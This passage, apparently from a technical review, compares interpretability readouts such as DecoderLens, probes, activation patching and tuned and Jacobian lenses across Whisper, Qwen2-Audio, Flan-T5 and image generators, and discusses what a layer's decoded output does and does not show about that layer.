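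The Javanese transcripts are still unusable, with a word error rate of 87.3%, but the character error rate fell by 5 points, so the spelling moved closer to what people said. In the paper's example, the last layer replaced many Javanese words with Indonesian ones, while layer 29 stayed closer to the Javanese sounds. This fits the researchers' suspicion about the last layers, though one example is weak evidence. Cebuano is the only language where early exit improved a transcript that someone might reasonably correct by hand, and it removed only 1.5 word errors per 100 words. The paper gives no margins of error for such small differences.

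### Why the results differ

| Study | Model | Encoder layers | Where the text becomes usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rees and colleagues | Whisper | 24 | about layer 16 |
| Langedijk and colleagues | Whisper-medium | 24 | layer 15 in the example |
| Glazer and colleagues | Whisper-large-v3 | 32 | layer 31 |
| Glazer and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio | 32 | layer 28 as reported, about 30 in the example |
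| *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders…* | Whisper-large-v2 | 32 | layer 29 about equals the last layer in four languages |

Language explains little of the difference between Whisper-medium and large-v3. Both studies included English and Spanish, and each found a similar pattern across its languages. Unfamiliar languages are a separate case, because the layer with the fewest word errors ranged from 24 to 29.

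Model size may not explain the looping, because large-v2 and large-v3 both have 32 encoder layers yet seem to behave differently at layer 29. Large-v2's error rate for Asturian at that layer is hard to reconcile with long loops in most transcripts, while large-v3 was already looping there on languages it usually transcribes well. The two versions differ in training data and in the number of frequency bands in their audio input, which is 80 for large-v2 and 128 for large-v3. The model version is the most likely cause, but the evidence is indirect because none of these studies ran both versions on the same recordings.

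Recording length may add to the difference. Glazer and colleagues' English and Spanish samples come from audiobooks, and their examples run to several sentences, while CoVoST 2 consists mostly of single short sentences. If upper layers mainly help with later words, as the hackathon project found, longer recordings should need more layers. Length cannot be the full explanation, since the Chinese example has only 12 characters and also failed until layer 31. Decoding settings could also matter. OpenAI's own Whisper program decodes the audio again when its text becomes too repetitive, so a study that used this feature would find fewer loops.

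The decoder clearly influences what the output looks like when decoding fails. At layer 0, before any of the encoder's main layers has run, Whisper typically outputs nothing, while Qwen2-Audio may output text about kids by a door. The decoder may also determine how early a transcript becomes readable, but this is unsettled because Alibaba probably changed the encoder too. Running Whisper-medium, large-v2 and large-v3 on the same short and long recordings, with the same decoding settings, would separate most of these causes. Without such a test, a layer number found in one version of Whisper is a poor guide to another version.

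## What a layer's output does and does not prove

### When the output is empty

If DecoderLens returns nothing at layer 12, this shows only that the decoder could not use the information in the form it had at that layer. For any input that the model goes on to get right, the layer must still hold the information in some form, and so must every layer below it, including the embeddings. This is because each layer works only with what the one below passes on, as the missing name in the NLLB example showed.

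The form can change through representational drift, in which different layers encode the same feature in different directions of the hidden state. Suppose an early layer encodes a feature as (1, 0) and the last layer encodes it as (0, 1). A decoder trained on the last layer would miss the feature in the early layer's output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* measured drift in the language model Pythia 12B by comparing the covariance of hidden states at different layers. Layers that were further apart were less similar, and the last layer often differed sharply from those before it. A similar jump could explain why Whisper-large-v3 gives readable text only from layer 31.

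Glazer and colleagues also trained linear probes on that encoder, but they did not compare the probes with the decoded text layer by layer. The table shows this comparison for a probe that distinguished four English accents, where guessing would score about 25%. The two tests used different recordings.

| Encoder layer | Accent probe | Typical decoded text |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.5% | empty or punctuation |
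| 15 | 64.5% | empty or punctuation |
| 20 | 79.0% | mostly empty |
| 25 | 82.5% | fragments, sometimes a sentence that starts correctly |
| 28 | 80.5% | often a repeated phrase |
| 31 | 78.5% | correct transcript |

These probe scores come from the paper's appendix. The main text reports a higher peak of 97.0% at layer 22. The appendix scores are consistent with a test set of 50 recordings per accent, while the main text describes 337 recordings in total, so the two sets of scores may come from different runs. In both, the probe does far better than guessing at layers where the decoder produces almost no text.

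But recovering an accent is much easier than recovering a transcript. The probes averaged the encoder's vectors over time, which preserves a property of the whole recording but loses the order of the words. Another set of probes came somewhat closer to the content of speech by sorting single spoken words into categories such as fruits, clothing and countries. Some pairs of categories were separable from layers 18 to 21, and average accuracy reached 85.6% at the last layer, compared with 50% for guessing. However, these probes may partly detect how the words sound, since countries were the easiest category and many of their names end in "-ia" or "-land".

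Whether a vector looks empty also depends on the method used to read it. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested whether the vector for each image patch in language models that accept images matches a sensible word. An AI judge rated 24% of the vectors interpretable when the researchers used the logit lens, and 68% when they compared the vectors with those of words inside real sentences. The sentences were image captions, which are full of words for visible things, and this may account for part of the gap.

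### Available and usable information

Since the information is always there in some form, a more useful question is how much more processing the model needs to use it. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer available when a linear probe can recover it from a hidden state, and ready when the model's own remaining layers can produce it from that state. The researchers gave language models a short Python program and a question about its result. To test readiness, they copied the hidden state at the last position into a prompt that contained the question but not the program, then ran the remaining layers.

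In their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, answers became ready an average of 10.7 layers after they became available, about 38% of the model's depth. Their definition rules out a negative gap, because an answer counts as ready only if the probe is also correct. A fairer figure is 74.2%, the share of cases in which the probe succeeded no later than the model's own layers.

DecoderLens is a stricter test of readiness because it also skips the remaining encoder layers. An empty output at layer 12 may mean that the transcript information is present but still needs processing by layers 13 to 24. Training a probe for the specific property at the same layer is the natural way to check.

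A failed probe does not prove that information is absent either. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, steered language models by adding to their hidden states a vector computed from worked examples of a task. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the logit lens failed at every layer. A small neural network could recover the answer in five of these ten cases, but none of the readouts Nadaf tried could in the other five. The lens readings came from runs without steering, which may not have contained the answer. Stronger evidence comes from the Llama and Gemma models, where successful steering barely changed the readings. Nadaf concludes that the vectors carry instructions for a task rather than its answer, so a search for the answer would miss them.

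### When the output is fluent

A fluent output can overstate what a layer encodes, because the decoder can produce fluent text with little information from the encoder. It did so from random noise in the logic model and at the early layers of Qwen2-Audio. The text is evidence about a layer only to the extent that it changes with the input.

The check that takes the least compute is to score each output against its own correct answer and then against the answers to other inputs, which requires no extra decoding. If the layer 8 outputs for 100 recordings match their own transcripts no better than they match other transcripts of similar length, they provide no evidence about what layer 8 holds.

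Another check is to replace the layer's states with ones that carry no information about the input, then run the decoder on them. Random noise is the simplest replacement, but it may be unlike anything the encoder produces. An average of the layer's states over many inputs is closer to what the layer usually produces. Another option is to use the states from a different input, since any text that stays the same after the swap probably comes from the decoder.

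Chen and colleagues build a similar baseline into their method. They run the prompt without the copied state and subtract those token scores from the scores with the copied state. The same subtraction could work for DecoderLens. Suppose that at some layer, the question about Colombia gives Paris a score of 6 and Bogotá a score of 5, so the decoder writes "Paris". If the average states give Paris 5.5 and Bogotá 1, then the states for this question raised Paris by only 0.5 and Bogotá by 4. They would contain good evidence for the right answer even though the output is wrong.

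### Where the model solves a subtask

Even if layer 12 reliably gives "Bogotá" and passes these checks, that doesn't prove the model normally finds the capital at layer 12. DecoderLens skips all the later encoder layers, so it shows what the decoder can do with a layer's output, but the intact model may reach its answer in another way. Langedijk and colleagues also acknowledge that the method cannot show which attention heads or units produced the result.

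Activation patching is better suited to such questions because it changes one component and lets the rest of the model run. Glazer and colleagues used it on 700 synthetic sentences in which an unexpected word sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote the likelier word in 153 of them. The researchers then replaced the activity of individual components with activity recorded while the model processed white noise. Disrupting encoder components corrected 130 of the 153 errors, which suggests that the encoder contributes to the preference for expected words. DecoderLens outputs might show "rice" at some layer, but they could not show what caused the error.

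This does not show that the cause lies only in the encoder. Disrupting decoder components corrected 126 of the errors, and the paper reports 136 corrected in total. If that total counts errors corrected by either route, 120 were correctable by both. Noise may also change some words just by disturbing the model. Patching the same components on the 547 sentences that Whisper got right would show how often this happens.

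Patching can sometimes trace an effect to a single head. On recordings that made Whisper repeat itself, intervening on one cross-attention head in decoder layer 18 reduced repetition by 78.1%. It would be useful to disable this head while decoding from encoder layer 30, where the repetition was worst. If this produced correct transcripts, layer 30 must already have held the words in a form the decoder could use, and the repetition would have come from the decoder.

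The component where a lens shows something most clearly may not be the best one to change. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) used trained lenses to look for toxic content in six kinds of component in an 8-billion-parameter model. The lenses showed the least toxicity in the outputs of the feed-forward networks, but modifying those outputs reduced toxicity the most. The rank correlation between how much toxicity the lenses showed in a component and how much modifying it reduced toxicity was −0.43. With only six items, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about two times in five, so the feed-forward result is more informative than the correlation.

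Intervention can also test whether later layers damage a correct answer, as the capitals results suggest. In cases where an answer had become ready but the final output was wrong, Chen and colleagues blended the earlier hidden state back into a later layer. This restored the correct answer in 47.8% of them. For Flan-T5, one could blend the states of layer 12 into layer 20 and let the last four layers run. If this fixed wrong answers without spoiling correct ones, it would be much stronger evidence of damage than a higher DecoderLens score at layer 12.

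### Training a map for each layer

One remedy for drift, which Langedijk and colleagues mention but did not try, is to train a map from each layer's states to the form of the last layer. The tuned lens does this for decoder-only models. For each layer $\ell$ it learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

Training brings the lens's token probabilities as close as possible to the model's own final probabilities. The target is the model's output rather than the correct answer, so the map has no incentive to learn facts that the model lacks. An encoder version would apply the map before the final normalisation and pass the result to the decoder:

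$$\mathrm{Dec}(f(A_i\,\mathrm{Enc}(w)_i + b_i))$$

The map may itself compute what the later layers normally would. The smallest Flan-T5 that Langedijk and colleagues tested has 1,024 numbers per state, which is enough for the vectors for all 193 country names to be linearly independent. If they are, some matrix sends each one exactly to any chosen target, including a vector that makes the decoder write the right capital. Such a map could score 100% at a layer that encodes only the country's name. Testing the map on countries left out of training would reveal this.

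A trained map can change the layer at which a computation seems to happen. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the mechanism for completing a phrase became visible about six layers earlier with a tuned lens than with the logit lens. The tuned lens could have this effect by correcting drift or by predicting the results of later computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that such prediction may hide intermediate steps. Toker and colleagues avoided trained maps in Diffusion Lens because such maps could add information.

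A simpler map has less capacity to do this. Nadaf's map only rescaled and shifted each number separately, which takes 8,192 parameters for a state of 4,096 numbers. A full matrix and offset take about 16.8 million. But the simpler map cannot undo a rotation, so its failure is weaker evidence than the failure of a full matrix and offset.

The Jacobian lens, a 2026 method for language models, derives its map from the model itself. It measures how small changes to a hidden state affect later states, averages these effects over many prompts, and uses the resulting matrix to read the state (*Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, 2026). *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) applied the lens to a question about the Mona Lisa. At 16% of the model's depth, the lens showed the names of other painters, while the logit lens showed nothing related.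 The same paper finds the method more useful for reading states than for intervening on them.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse this lens as a linear approximation of the later layers. Such an approximation could miss interactions such as XOR. Changing *a* from 0 to 1 turns "*a* XOR *d*" from false to true when *d* is 0, and from true to false when *d* is 1. If both values of *d* are equally common, the two effects cancel on average, and *a* appears to have no influence. More generally, such readings measure how accessible a prediction is and do not identify the layers that compute it, as *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) notes of the logit and tuned lenses.

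### Do simple things still come first with another decoder?

The DecoderLens results suggest that encoders handle simple things first: conjunctions before XOR, and transcription before translation. If this order comes from the encoder, it should also appear with a different decoder. Toker and colleagues provide a partial test with Deep Floyd, an image generator that uses a frozen T5-XXL encoder. The table shows the layers at which images began to match the prompt.

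| Prompt | Encoder layers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 4 to 16 | "A cow", layer 8 |
| One coloured object | 16 to 20 | "A yellow dolphin", layer 16 |
| Two coloured objects | 20 to 24 | "A pink snail and an orange donut", layer 24 |

Simple arithmetic could explain part of this order. If every object and every colour were correct 80% of the time, independently of the others, 80% of images with one object would be correct, but only 64% of those with one coloured object and 41% of those with two. Complex prompts would lag even if the encoder handled all their parts equally early.

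The mistakes are better evidence. In one example, the images contained a raccoon, a rocket, and the colours blue and pink, but the rocket was not blue until the last layer. The parts appeared before the model combined them correctly, much as layer 3 of the logic model treated each variable separately.

Rarity seems to matter as well as complexity. Images of common animals such as kangaroos became correct much earlier than images of rare ones such as dik-diks, a small antelope. In Deep Floyd, both colours often appeared before both objects, but in Stable Diffusion the objects came first. The two systems use different encoders (T5 and CLIP) and different image generators, so either difference could explain the order. A cleaner test would decode the same T5 states into images with Deep Floyd and into text with T5's own decoder.

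*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two readouts of the same states in Huginn-3.5B, a decoder-only model that repeats the same four blocks many times and then runs two final blocks, called the coda. One readout, the "coda lens", passes intermediate states through the coda before reading them. Langedijk and colleagues had proposed a similar extension of DecoderLens to the Universal Transformer, which also reuses its layers. They hoped that shared weights would make the intermediate states easier to interpret.

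In Huginn, the logit lens and the coda lens often disagreed. On arithmetic questions, the logit lens turned the fourth block's output into words such as "friendships" and "unity", while the coda lens gave digits. For the first block, the logit lens gave mostly digits, while the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". The coda lens probably works best on the fourth block because the coda normally receives that block's output.

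Lu and colleagues then chose the most readable block for each lens and followed 67 questions that the model answered correctly. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works step by step should arrive at 6 before 7. But with both lenses, the final answer ranked above the intermediate result in the early rounds, so there was little sign that the intermediate result came first.
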